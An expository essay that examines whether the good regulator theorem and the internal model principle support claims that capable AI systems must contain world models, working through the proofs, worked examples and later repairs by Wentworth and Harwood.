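# The internal model principle and the good regulator theorem as grounds for claims about world models in AI

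## Regulation, and three things "model" can mean

The good regulator theorem and the internal model principle are mathematical results from the 1970s about control, which means holding some quantity steady or keeping it on a set course, whether a device or an organism does it. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, proved the theorem for regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible. Francis and Wonham established the principle in papers of 1975 and 1976 for feedback controllers that keep working when the equipment around them changes. Writers on artificial intelligence now cite both results to support the larger claim that a capable AI system must contain a model of its world. *Business World Model* (2026) traces today's world models to both results and calls them "very close to the modern world model intuition". *What Must Generalist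 Agents Remember?* (2026) cites the good regulator theorem as the classical statement of what a competent agent must have learned about its environment.

The word "model" has at least three meanings in this literature, and whether the theorems support claims about world models in AI depends a great deal on which one is meant. Distinguishing them requires a little vocabulary from control theory.

### A thermostat and its surroundings

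Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, opens with the example of a house with a furnace and a thermostat. The plant is the thing being controlled, here the house and its furnace. The controller, inside the thermostat on the wall, computes what the furnace should do. Conant and Ashby call the controller a "regulator". Engineers tend to reserve that word for a controller that holds an output steady against disturbances, and they speak of tracking when the target moves, as when the owner programs the thermostat to go from 55°F to 65°F at six in the morning.

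The state of a system is the set of quantities that, together with outside inputs, determines what the system does next. For the house, this includes the temperature of the walls as well as the air, since warm walls keep heating a room after the furnace stops. The thermostat reads only the air temperature in one room, so a fire there can leave other rooms cold. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) makes the same distinction between state and observation for AI agents, which may observe only part of the state they act on.

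The exosystem is the outside process that generates the signals a controller must track or reject, and the controller has no influence on it. In the house example, it covers both the daily rise and fall of the outdoor temperature and the programmed schedule of settings, neither of which changes when the furnace runs. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, compares the exosystem to an orchestra, and the controller and plant to an attentive but passive audience.

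The difference between a thermostat's setting and its reading is the error. An ordinary thermostat works by error feedback, which means it responds only to the error. This is convenient because the thermostat needs no information about what caused the error. If somebody opens a window, the furnace comes on, but only after the room has cooled.

Feedback can also leave a steady error. Suppose the furnace burns in proportion to the error. At zero error it gives no heat, so on a cold day the room settles somewhat below the setting, where the error is large enough for the furnace to replace the heat being lost. Pearson's chapter calculates the same effect for a car's cruise control set to 65 mph. Without feedback, a 1% slope slows the car by 5 mph. With strong feedback, the slope slows it by only about 0.05 mph, but the car now runs about 0.6 mph slow even on the flat. Stronger feedback shrinks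 this remaining error, up to the point where the loop becomes unstable. Eliminating it requires something more inside the controller, and the internal model principle describes what that must be.

A regulator can also sense the disturbance itself instead of waiting for an error. With a thermometer on the outside wall, a furnace can come on when the weather turns cold, before the room does. Engineers call this feedforward, and Conant and Ashby call it cause-controlled regulation. Their example is a cow. A centre in the cow's brain generates heat when the blood cools, but if icy air is blown past the cow, its temperature rises without falling first, because the skin has already sensed the cold. They thought error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior", since some deviation must always occur before it acts. They wrote the rest of their paper with cause-controlled regulation in mind, though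 they held that the theorem covers both kinds. Francis and Wonham's principle is about error feedback, so the two results that people cite together grew out of different control arrangements. Their measures of success also differ. Wonham reports that error feedback plus the right internal model brings the final error to exactly zero, whereas Conant and Ashby also count the deviations along the way.

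### Entropy, homomorphism, isomorphism

Conant and Ashby measure success by entropy, which measures how spread out a set of outcomes is. If outcome z occurs with probability p(z), the entropy is H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2. A room that is comfortable half the time and cold the other half has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy falls to about 0.47 bits if the room is comfortable nine times in ten, and to zero if it is always comfortable. Outcomes do not have to be numerical, so entropy also works for categories, such as the species of fish in a trawl. Entropy does not measure whether an outcome is good, so a room that is always freezing also has zero entropy.

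Homomorphism and isomorphism are exact versions of "has the same structure". For example, the hours on a clock that counts from 0 to 23 can be translated to those on a clock that counts from 0 to 11 by subtracting 12 whenever the hour is 12 or more. Ticking the 24-hour clock and then translating gives the same result as translating and then ticking the 12-hour clock. In symbols, h(f(x)) = g(h(x)), where f and g are the ticks of the 24-hour and 12-hour clocks and h is the translation. A map with this property is a homomorphism. It may lose detail, in this case whether it is morning or afternoon. If it pairs the states one to one, it loses nothing and is an isomorphism, like the map that matches each hour on a 24-hour digital clock to the same hour on a clock that spells the hours out.

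Many simplifications fail the test. If the hours from 6 to 17 are labelled "day" and the rest "night", the label does not determine the next label, because an hour after 10 it is still day but an hour after 17 it is night. A system is autonomous if its next state depends only on its own present state, which is true of both clocks but not of the day-and-night label. At the other extreme, a clock with a single position that never changes is a homomorphic image of every autonomous system. A homomorphism therefore means little until we know how much detail it preserves.

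Conant and Ashby knew that "model" is hard to define. They start with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, which anyone would call a model, and move by small steps to a relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, then to a subway map on which only the connections are right. They find no natural boundary between models and other things. They concede that one could make nearly any assertion about models true "simply by adjusting the definitions". This concern applies to the title of their own paper and to much that has been written since.

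### Three meanings

The weakest meaning is a map from the system's states to the regulator's actions. A thermostat with the rule "below the setting, furnace on; otherwise, furnace off" has such a map, because the rule assigns one action to each room temperature. The pattern of furnace activity is in that sense an image of the pattern of room temperatures. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator is a model in this sense. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn to act from reward, would call such a map, which contains no prediction, a deterministic policy.

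A controller can also contain a copy of the system's dynamics. Imagine a thermostat with an internal oscillator that rises and falls over 24 hours in step with the outdoor temperature, so that the furnace gets its daily pattern of extra heat from the oscillator even while the error stays at zero. The oscillator runs forward by itself, as the weather does. It is an internal model in the sense of the internal model principle, and it copies the exosystem, which need not include the house. By definition, the exosystem does not respond to the controller, so a copy of it has no input for the controller's actions. Running the copy forward can predict when the night will be coldest, but not what would happen to the bedroom if the furnace stayed off until four. The essay *The Internal Model Principle*, a plain-language account of the mathematics, discusses whether this kind of model corresponds to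 an agent's world model, and puts the answer somewhere between "sort of" and "no".

People who say that an AI system has a world model usually mean that it has a predictor that takes an action as one of its inputs. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an approximation, with bounded error, to the transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ given the present state s and the agent's action a. A thermostat with such a predictor could plan. Say it is midnight, the room is at 55°F, and the owner wants 65°F at six. The predictor gives a gain of 3 degrees for every hour the furnace is on and a loss of 2 degrees for every hour it is off. Chaining these predictions shows that the furnace can stay off until 1:36 and must then run until six. The calculation uses predictions about furnace schedules that the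 thermostat never carries out. Neither the card with the on-off rule nor the oscillator makes such predictions.

Usage is looser than this. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, surveyed over 400 works and found that the meaning of "world model" varies from field to field. Computer-vision researchers, for example, often apply the term to video generators. The survey still treats the transition from a state and an action to the next state as the core of the concept. Zhu defines the term broadly, as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions, but distinguishes passive prediction from prediction conditioned on actions, and both from a policy.

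Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, define a world model roughly as a homomorphic image of the world that some simple function can read off from a trained network's internal activity. This definition is less demanding in that it leaves the effects of actions to future work, but it is stricter about how the network gets its answers. A program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences does not count as having a model of the game.

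These three meanings may all be degrees of one thing. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes a continuum from the worm *C. elegans*, whose largely preconfigured dynamics switch it between a few ways of moving, to AI world models with states and actions. Even if this is right, proving that a system lies somewhere on the continuum doesn't show that it has a world model of the kind used in AI.

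### From Craik to the two theorems

The idea that minds work by modelling is older than either theorem. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) hypothesized that thought imitates external processes. A person translates events into symbols, derives further symbols, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world, much as an engineer can find out whether a bridge design will hold without sending a train over it. By a model, Craik meant a physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like a tide but adds up oscillations so that its output follows the water level.

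The tide predictor is a model only in the sense of copied dynamics, since no setting of its pulleys moves the sea. Craik wanted the mind's model to include actions as well. In the chapter's best-known passage, he describes an organism with a "small-scale model" in its head of both the outside world and its own possible actions, which lets it try out alternatives and pick the best before a situation arises. Craik was thus describing an action-conditioned predictor used for planning in 1943.

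The British researcher W. Ross Ashby was known in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, partly for the Homeostat, a machine that stabilised itself (W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive). His book *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) already covered isomorphic and homomorphic machines and the error-controlled regulator, and its last third was about regulation and control. His 1970 paper with Conant combined these ideas. Conant and Ashby wrote that people had regarded making a model as only one of many ways to build a regulator, and that their theorem made it compulsory. In their final sentence they extended this to the brain, writing that there could no longer be any question whether it models its environment, because "it must". The theorem appears to prove Craik's hypothesis, except that Craik's model included the organism's possible actions as things to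 try out, and the map in the theorem only assigns an action to each state.

Control engineers arrived at internal models by a different route, which Wonham traces back to the 1930s, when work at the Bell Telephone Laboratories gave feedback a sound mathematical basis. In the 1970s, research showed that a controller needs both error feedback and an internal model to keep tracking perfectly while the plant's parameters vary. In their 1976 paper, which *Business World Model* quotes, Francis and Wonham call for a "suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure of the disturbance and reference signals". That year Wonham also published a more abstract version that used sets and functions instead of linear equations. Wonham, too, later quoted Craik as a forerunner, but ended that discussion by conceding that the principle captures only a primitive "intelligence" and that learning and real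 problem-solving remain open questions.

### The claim under test

People want these theorems to show that capability implies a structured world model. That is, any AI system that does well enough on a wide enough range of tasks must contain an organised predictor of what its environment will do under different actions, in a form the system can use to choose among them. A result that infers internal structure from the behaviour that training or evolution selects for is called a selection theorem. A theorem about behaviour alone may not show that the world model is structured, because two programs can behave identically while only one of them keeps its predictions in an identifiable part.

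The claim is far from obvious. Richens and colleagues recall Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from interacting with it directly, without explicit internal representations. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points out that classical results in control theory show that one can build an optimal controller around a world model, or around a running estimate of the hidden state, but not that every good controller works that way.

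Experiments give some support, but it is uneven. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) summarises studies from 2021 to 2024 in which researchers found representations of game positions and geographical coordinates inside language models. It also lists work from 2023 and 2024 in which models lost track of states over several steps, or proved fragile when researchers perturbed the task's structure. Those models are now old and, more importantly, such results cover only the networks that researchers have examined.

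The difference between an observed regularity and a proved one matters in practice for AI safety. Richens and colleagues list several safety proposals that need an accurate predictive model of an agent and its environment, for example to verify a plan before the agent acts on it. Human overseers may be unable to supply such a model in a domain that the agent handles better than they do. If every sufficiently capable agent had to contain one, overseers could try to extract it from the agent. A theorem would also apply to systems that nobody has built yet, or whose internals an outside examiner cannot see. If a theorem guaranteed that the model exists, an examiner who could not find it should suspect the search method, whereas without that guarantee the agent may not contain a model at all.

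All of this holds only for systems that satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and only for the kind of model the theorem is about. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but they do not conclude that the agent plans with it. Someone could recover such a model, use it to simulate the environment quite accurately, and still not know how the agent chooses its actions.

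## Conant and Ashby's theorem, step by step

The proof of the good regulator theorem is short and uses only elementary probability. Its critics mostly accept the central argument but object to the much larger claims in the paper's title and abstract.

### The setup

Conant and Ashby start from an account of regulation that Sommerhoff published in 1950, and illustrate it with a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbances D include the angle of the bird's flight, the wind and the light. The regulator's events R take place in the hunter's brain, and S covers everything else in the dynamics of bird and gun. Z is the set of possible outcomes, and G is the subset in which the shot hits the bird. The hunter is a good regulator if the outcome falls in G whatever the disturbance.

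Conant and Ashby then drop two of these five sets. They consider three measures of success: whether the outcome falls in G, how small its root-mean-square deviation is, and how low its entropy H(Z) is. They choose entropy, and from there on G plays no part. D drops out too, because the proof never mentions where the regulator gets its information. What remains is this:

- a set S of system states, with a fixed probability p(s) for each state
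- a set R of actions open to the regulator
- a set Z of outcomes, and a function ψ that assigns an outcome ψ(r, s) to each action r in each state s
- the regulator itself, which is a conditional distribution p(R|S), meaning a list of the probabilities of each action in each state

Together these fix the probability of each outcome z, which is the sum of p(s) · p(r|s) over all pairs of action r and state s for which ψ(r, s) = z. A regulator is optimal if its H(Z) is as low as p(S) and ψ allow. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator acts according to a function h from S to R, so it always takes the same action in the same state.

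### The lemma and the last step

The main step in the proof is a lemma that, in an optimal regulator, all actions with positive probability in a given state lead to the same outcome.

Suppose this were false. Then in some state s the regulator sometimes takes action r₁, which leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂. Suppose also that z₁ is at least as probable as z₂ over all states. Now change the regulator so that in state s it takes r₁ slightly more often and r₂ slightly less often. This moves a small probability Δ from z₂ to z₁ and leaves the other outcomes' probabilities unchanged. The probabilities of z₁ and z₂ are now more unequal, which lowers the entropy. (The initial rate of change is log(p(z₂)/p(z₁)), which is negative if z₁ is more probable. If the two start equal, the rate is zero at first, but any shift still lowers the entropy.) So the original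 regulator did not minimize entropy, which contradicts the assumption that it was optimal.

By the lemma, an optimal regulator may still vary its action within a state, but all the actions it uses there lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby therefore pick one of these actions for each state, give it probability one, and give the others probability zero. H(Z) stays the same, and the table of probabilities now contains only ones and zeros, so it defines a function h from S to R. They call this regulator the simplest "in an obvious sense", but "simplest" here means only that it has no redundant randomness, and h may still be very complicated.

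Conant and Ashby also assume that all optimal regulators produce the same outcome probabilities, because they think the alternative would only complicate the proof. Harwood considers this assumption unnecessary and proves a more general result without it in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. The lemma applies to one regulator at a time, so it doesn't matter whether other optimal regulators produce different outcome probabilities.

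### A system with three states

Let S and R each be {0, 1, 2}, with the three states in S equally likely, and let the outcome be the remainder when s + r is divided by 3.

| State | Outcome if r = 0 | Outcome if r = 1 | Outcome if r = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| s = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| s = 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A regulator that always takes action 0 leaves the outcome equal to the state. The three outcomes are then equally likely, and the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The rule r = −s mod 3 takes action 0 in state 0, action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in state 2. The outcome is then 0 every time, so the entropy is zero.

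Suppose the regulator follows this rule except that in state 0 it takes action 1 one time in ten. Outcome 1 then occurs one time in thirty, and the entropy is about 0.21 bits. This regulator violates the lemma's condition because the two actions it takes in state 0 lead to different outcomes. The proof shows how to improve it by moving probability back towards action 0.

Randomness would be redundant if there were a fourth action, 3, with the same effect as action 0. A regulator that tosses a coin between 0 and 3 whenever the state is 0 would still keep the outcome's entropy at zero, but its action would not be a function of the state. Conant and Ashby's last step removes this randomness.

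The example also violates Conant and Ashby's assumption that all optimal regulators produce the same outcome probabilities. The rules r = 1 − s and r = 2 − s (both mod 3) also give zero entropy, since the outcome is always 1 under the first and always 2 under the second. The theorem still holds, because each of these rules is a function of the state. But because Conant and Ashby dropped G, they have no grounds for preferring one of the three outcomes to another.

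Harwood points out another odd feature of minimising entropy. The best action in one state depends on what the regulator does in the others, whereas someone maximising expected utility can work out the best action for each state separately. Action 0 is right in state 0 only if the regulator also produces outcome 0 in the other states. If it follows r = −s in state 0 and r = 1 − s in the other two, the entropy is 0.92 bits, even though either rule would reduce it to zero if used in all three states.

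Here h is a plausible model because it matches each state with its own action, but the theorem also accepts functions that don't. Suppose the outcome depends only on the state, so that ψ(r, s) = s. Every regulator then gives an outcome entropy of 1.58 bits, so that is the minimum and every regulator is optimal. All 27 functions from {0, 1, 2} to {0, 1, 2} therefore meet the theorem's standard for a model. One of them is the regulator that always takes action 0, which is a model of the system only in the sense that the clock with a single position is an image of every clock. Another is r = s, which copies the state perfectly but has no effect on the outcome.

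A constant regulator can also be perfect when actions matter a great deal, so the point doesn't depend on this example, which might not seem to count as regulation because the actions have no effect. Suppose we change only action 0 in the table, so that it closes a shutter and makes the outcome 0 whatever the state. A regulator that keeps the shutter closed has zero entropy and needs no information about the state.

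How much detail h preserves therefore depends on ψ. In the original table, no single action produces outcome 0 in two different states, so a regulator that always reaches outcome 0 has to respond differently to all three. With the shutter, one action is enough for all three states. The theorem guarantees that h exists, but whether h has to carry information about the system depends on the regulation problem.

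### The title and the proof

The title of the 1970 paper is a claim about every good regulator, but Conant and Ashby's first comment on the theorem is that "not all optimal regulators are models of their regulands" (the systems they regulate). They add that the exceptions are all "unnecessarily complex", like the regulator with the coin. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) conclude that the 1970 paper does not strictly prove its title even on its own terms.

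It matters little that the theorem does not hold for every good regulator. The regulator with the coin produces the same outcomes as its simplified version, and it would be strange if the coin determined whether the regulator has a model.

In the theorem, "good" means exactly optimal. The theorem therefore does not apply to the regulator with an entropy of 0.21 bits, even though that regulator is nearly perfect, and Conant and Ashby prove no approximate version. Li and colleagues doubt that the theorem is immediately useful for neural networks, partly because its premises are "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings". They still credit Conant and Ashby's idea of defining a model by isomorphism as a point of reference for their own definition.

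The largest gap concerns the word "model". Conant and Ashby claim in the abstract that the regulator must be "isomorphic with the system being regulated", but the theorem supplies only the function h, which may map many states to one action and so need not be an isomorphism. They later call the relation a type of isomorphism and compare it to an earlier formula, but they had introduced that formula as the definition of a homomorphism between two black boxes.

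Even calling the mapping a homomorphism overstates the result. The clock test, h(f(x)) = g(h(x)), compares two systems that both run forward in time. Conant and Ashby write out a test of this kind for machines with internal states, but they do not use it in the proof. Their S has no rule f that leads from one state to the next, so there is no rule to preserve, and every function counts as a homomorphism, including the constant ones.

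Adding such a rule can break the relation. Suppose the state cycles through 0, 1 and 2, and the regulator works a flood gate that should be open in states 0 and 1 and closed in state 2. Let the outcome be 0 when the gate is in the right position and 1 otherwise. A regulator that always positions the gate correctly is optimal, and its actions repeat the sequence open, open, closed. "Open" is sometimes followed by "open" and sometimes by "closed", so the current action does not determine the next one, just as the label "day" did not determine the next label. The actions are a function of the system's state, but they do not form a smaller working copy of the system.

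Conant and Ashby say that their formulation also covers regulation with memory, provided one defines the sets suitably. For instance, each element of S could be the whole history of the tide instead of its present level, and h would then assign an action to each history. The regulator could respond to the past, but h would still contain no prediction of what the tide will do next. They also allow p(S) to change slowly, in which case the best h changes with it and they speak of a time-varying model. The proof does not address how the regulator would find the new h.

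A commenter on Harwood's post raised several of these points, complained that the regulator never sees the outcome, and asked for a practical example. The reply was that the setup is "a toy model" and that one could picture a process that repeats at every step with no memory of the previous one.

### What the regulator can see

Conant and Ashby describe the regulator as p(R|S), which lets its action depend on the full state of the system. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that this differs from the problem they first describe, in which the regulator receives information about disturbances, and that they do not point out the change.

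The original theorem does not cover regulators that observe only part of the system's state, such as Harwood's example of a regulator limited to the first five bits of a ten-bit state. In the three-state example, suppose a sensor can distinguish state 0 from the other two but not state 1 from state 2. Whatever action the regulator takes when the sensor reads "not 0", states 1 and 2 lead to different outcomes. The lowest outcome entropy it can achieve is 0.92 bits, with one outcome two-thirds of the time and another the rest. The rule r = −s is still optimal in the theorem's sense, but this regulator cannot follow it. An ordinary thermostat has the same limitation, since it cannot measure the temperature of the walls.

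The conclusion that the regulator's action is a function of the state is also less interesting when the regulator receives the full state as its input. Wentworth notes that a regulator could pass its input through unchanged and still count as a model of a very complex system.

Conant and Ashby claim a stronger kind of modelling for the arrangement in which the same disturbance reaches both the system and the regulator. Suppose there are six disturbances, numbered 0 to 5, and each disturbance d puts the three-state system into state d mod 3. Disturbances 0 and 3 both lead to state 0. A regulator with the spare action could respond to disturbance 0 with action 0 and to disturbance 3 with action 3, and still succeed. The simplest regulator responds to both in the same way, because it must ignore differences between disturbances that make no difference to the state. This constraint depends on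 the disturbance completely determining the state, a condition that Wentworth keeps in the first step of a repair of the theorem and drops in the next.

Harwood calls the theorem "behavioural" as opposed to "structural" because it still only relates the regulator's inputs to its outputs and leaves open what happens in between. One device might implement r = −s with a table of three rows, another by subtraction, and a third by simulating the system under each possible action and choosing the best. The theorem does not distinguish between these devices, although only the third has a world model. Wentworth likewise points out that an optimal regulator without needless noise behaves as if it first reconstructs the system's state and then acts on it, but it need not actually reconstruct anything.

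### How the paper has fared

The mathematician John Baez wrote in a 2016 blog post that he got stuck reading the paper. He found that it used basic notation in nonstandard ways and did not state its hypotheses and conclusion clearly, so he proved his own guess at the core of the theorem. Conant and Ashby do, for instance, write the composition of two mappings in three different ways, choosing whichever they think "best gives the meaning".

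Wentworth was harsher, and wrote that the title and summary may be the "most misleading" on any mathematics paper Wentworth has seen. Wentworth considers the claim false if making a model has its usual meaning of reconstructing a system's variables or structure from information about them. Conant and Ashby do warn in their introduction that the title needs qualifications, and when they restate the theorem they say in what sense the regulator is a model. Readers who reach the proof can see what they proved, but people repeat the title without the qualifications.

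*Foundational Papers in Complexity Science* includes a commentary by Crutchfield, *Requisite Complexity*, that connects Conant and Ashby's article to modern work on nonlinear dynamics and information theory. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, calls the theorem influential but repeats the criticisms that its definitions of "model" and "goodness" are loose and that the proof does not clearly establish the headline claim.

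Other writers take the theorem's title at face value. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues against people who cite the theorem as evidence that machines could be conscious. It grants "entirely" that regulation requires an internal model, and objects only to the step from there to consciousness. The concession is unnecessary, because nothing in the 1970 proof shows that the regulator has a model inside it. The paper's wording, that a regulator must "contain" a model, also goes beyond the theorem's title, in which the regulator must "be" one.

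### The claim about the brain

Conant and Ashby hoped from the start for a result about the brain. They write in their introduction that a proof would give neurophysiology a theoretical basis and predict modes of brain operation for experimenters to look for. In the abstract they state as a corollary that the brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment. They compare the brain to the heart, saying that two centuries earlier people assumed whatever the heart did was right. Engineers, they say, now know enough about pumping to specify what the heart ought to do and measure how well it does it. They expected the theory of regulation to supply a similar standard for the brain.

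The corollary is weaker when "model" is read only in the sense the theorem proves. A brain that minimises the entropy of outcomes, sees the full state of its environment and doesn't randomise unnecessarily will take the same action whenever the environment is in the same state. A set of reflexes could do that. The corollary mentions learning, but the proof only compares finished regulators. Any mechanism with the right responses satisfies the corollary, so it doesn't identify a structure that experimenters could look for in the brain. Low entropy is also not the same as survival, because death is the most predictable outcome available to an animal.

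Virgo and colleagues point out that artificial life researchers have built many agents that perform tasks with apparently no internal model, and they take this as a sign that the theorem does not generalise easily. But the theorem is too weak for such agents to be counterexamples, even if they seem to conflict with its title. Conant and Ashby's definition of a model requires only a map from what the agent senses to what it does. An agent whose sensors drive its motors directly has such a map, though it may well lack a predictor.

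### What the theorem is good for

The best defence of the theorem is Conant and Ashby's second comment, that anyone looking for the best regulator need only consider the functions from S to R. In the three-state example, a regulator that may randomise has two free probabilities in each state, so the designer would have to search a six-dimensional continuum. The theorem narrows the search to 27 functions.

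A regulator that randomises behaves like one that draws a function from S to R at random and then follows it. Its outcome probabilities are an average of those the functions would produce, and the entropy of an average is never less than the average of the entropies. At least one of the functions must therefore do at least as well as the mixture. This is a sound and useful result about optimal control with full information, and it is not limited to linear systems or numerical outcomes.

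The reduction leaves finitely many candidates out of infinitely many, but that can still be a great many. Harwood's ten-bit system with just two actions has 2¹⁰²⁴ candidate functions, a number with 309 digits. To choose among them, a designer would normally want to know how actions and states combine to produce outcomes, which means knowing something about ψ.

Conant and Ashby seem to have had this kind of knowledge in mind when they described a designer who starts work on an airport's traffic control by modelling the flow of aircraft. They thought their theorem would relieve the designer of the "nagging fear" that the effort was wasted. But a model of the traffic is a model of S and ψ, and the theorem is about h. In the three-state example, someone who knew nothing about remainders could try each of the 27 functions for a while, keep one with the steadiest outcomes, and get an optimal regulator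 without having modelled the system.

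## Repairs that force a regulator to store information

Trial and error can find a perfect regulator for the three-state system without any model of it. This is consistent with the 1970 theorem, which describes only the regulator's behaviour. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth changes the problem in stages until every regulator that solves it has to store information about the system. The early changes make the theorem more realistic, but it still describes only behaviour. The last change gives the regulator a memory that it must fill before it receives its task.

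### Acting on partial evidence

Wentworth replaces entropy with expected utility. Each outcome z now has a value u(z), and the regulator makes the average value as high as possible. This restores the difference between good and bad outcomes that Conant and Ashby lost when they dropped G. The regulator also no longer sees the state S. It sees evidence X, which may leave S uncertain. After an observation x, the expected utility of an action r is

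Σₛ P(s | x) · E[u(Z) | r, s]

The observation enters this sum only through P(s | x), the posterior probability of each state given the observation. If two observations produce the same posterior, an action that is best after one is also best after the other. For example, a radio forecast and a newspaper forecast might both imply a 70% chance of frost, in which case a furnace gains nothing by responding to them differently. Wentworth excludes regulators that respond differently anyway, much as Conant and Ashby excluded unnecessary randomness. In the remaining regulators, the action is a function of the posterior. If the observation determines the state, this function reduces to Conant and Ashby's h.

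Wentworth was not sure that the same holds when the regulator minimises entropy, because the best response to one observation then depends on the responses to the others. Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proved in January 2025 that it does. Suppose that after some observation the regulator sometimes takes action r₁ and sometimes r₂. Its outcome distribution is then an average of the two it would get by always taking r₁ or always taking r₂ after that observation. As with the mixtures of functions in the original setting, one of the fixed choices gives lower entropy, unless the two distributions are identical and the randomness is redundant. The same comparison works for two observations that have the same posterior but get different actions.

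For example, suppose the sensor that distinguishes state 0 from the other two states, but not state 1 from state 2, prints "not 0" in red or green ink at random. A regulator that takes action 0 in state 0 and action 2 whenever the sensor prints "not 0" has an outcome entropy of 0.92 bits. If it instead takes action 2 on red and action 1 on green, outcome 0 still occurs two-thirds of the time, but the remaining third splits evenly between outcomes 1 and 2, and the entropy rises to 1.25 bits. Using either action for both colours would keep the entropy at 0.92 bits, so the increase comes from reacting to the colour.

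Harwood's version also allows partly random outcomes and keeps the original measure of success, but it is no closer to showing that the regulator contains anything. Harwood notes that one can read the posterior as an ordinary conditional probability, without supposing that the regulator has beliefs.

### A memory between the evidence and the task

In Wentworth's final version, the regulator first receives X and decides what to keep in a memory M. It then loses access to X and receives a second input Y, which determines its task (Wentworth calls this the game). The regulator chooses its action using only M and Y. To save storage, M should hold as little information as possible while still allowing optimal play in every task.

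The proof compares two observations, x and x′. For simplicity, Wentworth assumes that each observation has only one optimal strategy, where a strategy specifies what to do in each possible task.

Suppose x and x′ produce the same posterior. Then, for every task, the same strategy is optimal after x and after x′. A memory that distinguished them would hold information that never affects an action, so the smallest memory stores the same value for both.

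If the posteriors differ, Wentworth assumes that the tasks are varied enough that at least one has a different best action after x than after x′. M must then differ too, because otherwise the regulator would take the same action in both cases of that task and be wrong after x or after x′.

Together, these show that two observations lead to the same M exactly when they lead to the same posterior. The smallest sufficient memory therefore stores only the posterior over S given X, up to a choice of encoding. Wentworth says that the conclusion also holds without assuming that there is only one optimal strategy, though the proof is longer.

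### Ten flips of a coin

Let S be the unknown bias of a coin, meaning its probability θ of landing heads, and let X be the results of ten flips. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences. If p(θ) describes what the regulator should expect about the bias beforehand, the posterior after a sequence with h heads is proportional to

p(θ) · θʰ · (1 − θ)¹⁰⁻ʰ

This formula doesn't depend on the order of the flips, so M needs to store only the number of heads, which has 11 possible values. If all biases are equally likely initially, the full sequence has an entropy of about 8.4 bits and the count has about 3.5 bits.

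The tasks must require the regulator to distinguish all 11 values. Suppose the task set by Y is to choose between a prize if the next flip is heads and the same prize with a known probability λ. With all biases equally likely beforehand, the probability of another head is (h + 1)/12, which is 0.58 after six heads and 0.67 after seven. If λ is 0.6, the regulator should choose the known probability after six heads and the coin after seven, so a regulator that stored both counts as the same value would sometimes choose wrongly. Ten values of λ, one between each pair of neighbouring probabilities, are enough to force the regulator to distinguish all 11 counts.

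If λ is always 0.5, however, the regulator only needs to remember whether most flips were heads, which takes one bit. (After exactly five heads, both choices are equally good.) Nayebi proves a similar result in a more general setting, where perfect play on even bets need not reveal the underlying probabilities, but play at many different odds does.

A large number of tasks may still not be varied enough. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) considers agents with two actions whose outcomes are points in a plane, where the cost is the squared distance from a goal. The goal g can be anywhere in the plane, so there are infinitely many tasks. Yet the difference in expected cost between actions a and b is

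(E|Zₐ|² − E|Z_b|²) − 2g · (E[Zₐ] − E[Z_b])

The first bracket is one number and the second is a vector with two components, so three numbers are enough to choose the better action for every goal, however complicated the posterior is.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) covers the other extreme, an agent with a single goal. It calculates how much can be learned about an environment from a policy that is optimal for one reward function. The environment has n states and m actions, and every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand. Exchanging the effects of two actions turns an environment that suits one policy into an equally likely environment that suits another, so each of the mⁿ deterministic policies is optimal in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore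 gives n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With three states and two actions this is 3 bits, though it takes 12 independent probabilities to describe the environment.

The quantity in this result, n log m, is also the number of bits needed to write down the policy, which picks one of m actions in each of n states. So the "implicit world model" it measures is again a map from states to actions, together with what an outsider could infer from that map. Harwood and colleagues say explicitly that they make no claim about the form of an internal model.

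### How much of a model the memory is

Wentworth's last version goes well beyond the 1970 theorem. The three devices that could implement r = −s share only their behaviour, whereas every device that solves the coin problem with the smallest possible memory has 11 distinguishable memory states, one for each possible number of heads. Anyone who could read the memory before Y arrived would know how many heads the device had seen, so the device stores information about the world internally.

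However, Wentworth builds the memory into the problem by cutting off the regulator's access to X before the task arrives. The theorem establishes what the memory contains, assuming that everything the regulator learns from X has to pass through it. A regulator that could consult a written record of the flips when the task arrived would not have to remember anything.

The argument also depends on the requirement that M be as small as possible. Without it, a regulator could keep all ten flips in order and play as well as one that keeps only the count. One could still work out the posterior from its memory, but a recording of ten coin flips is hardly a model of the coin. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes the memories of learned systems as approximations to the posterior, limited by capacity and data. Some of the designs it covers keep a history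 of inputs or an external memory bank, and nothing guarantees that these discard irrelevant information.

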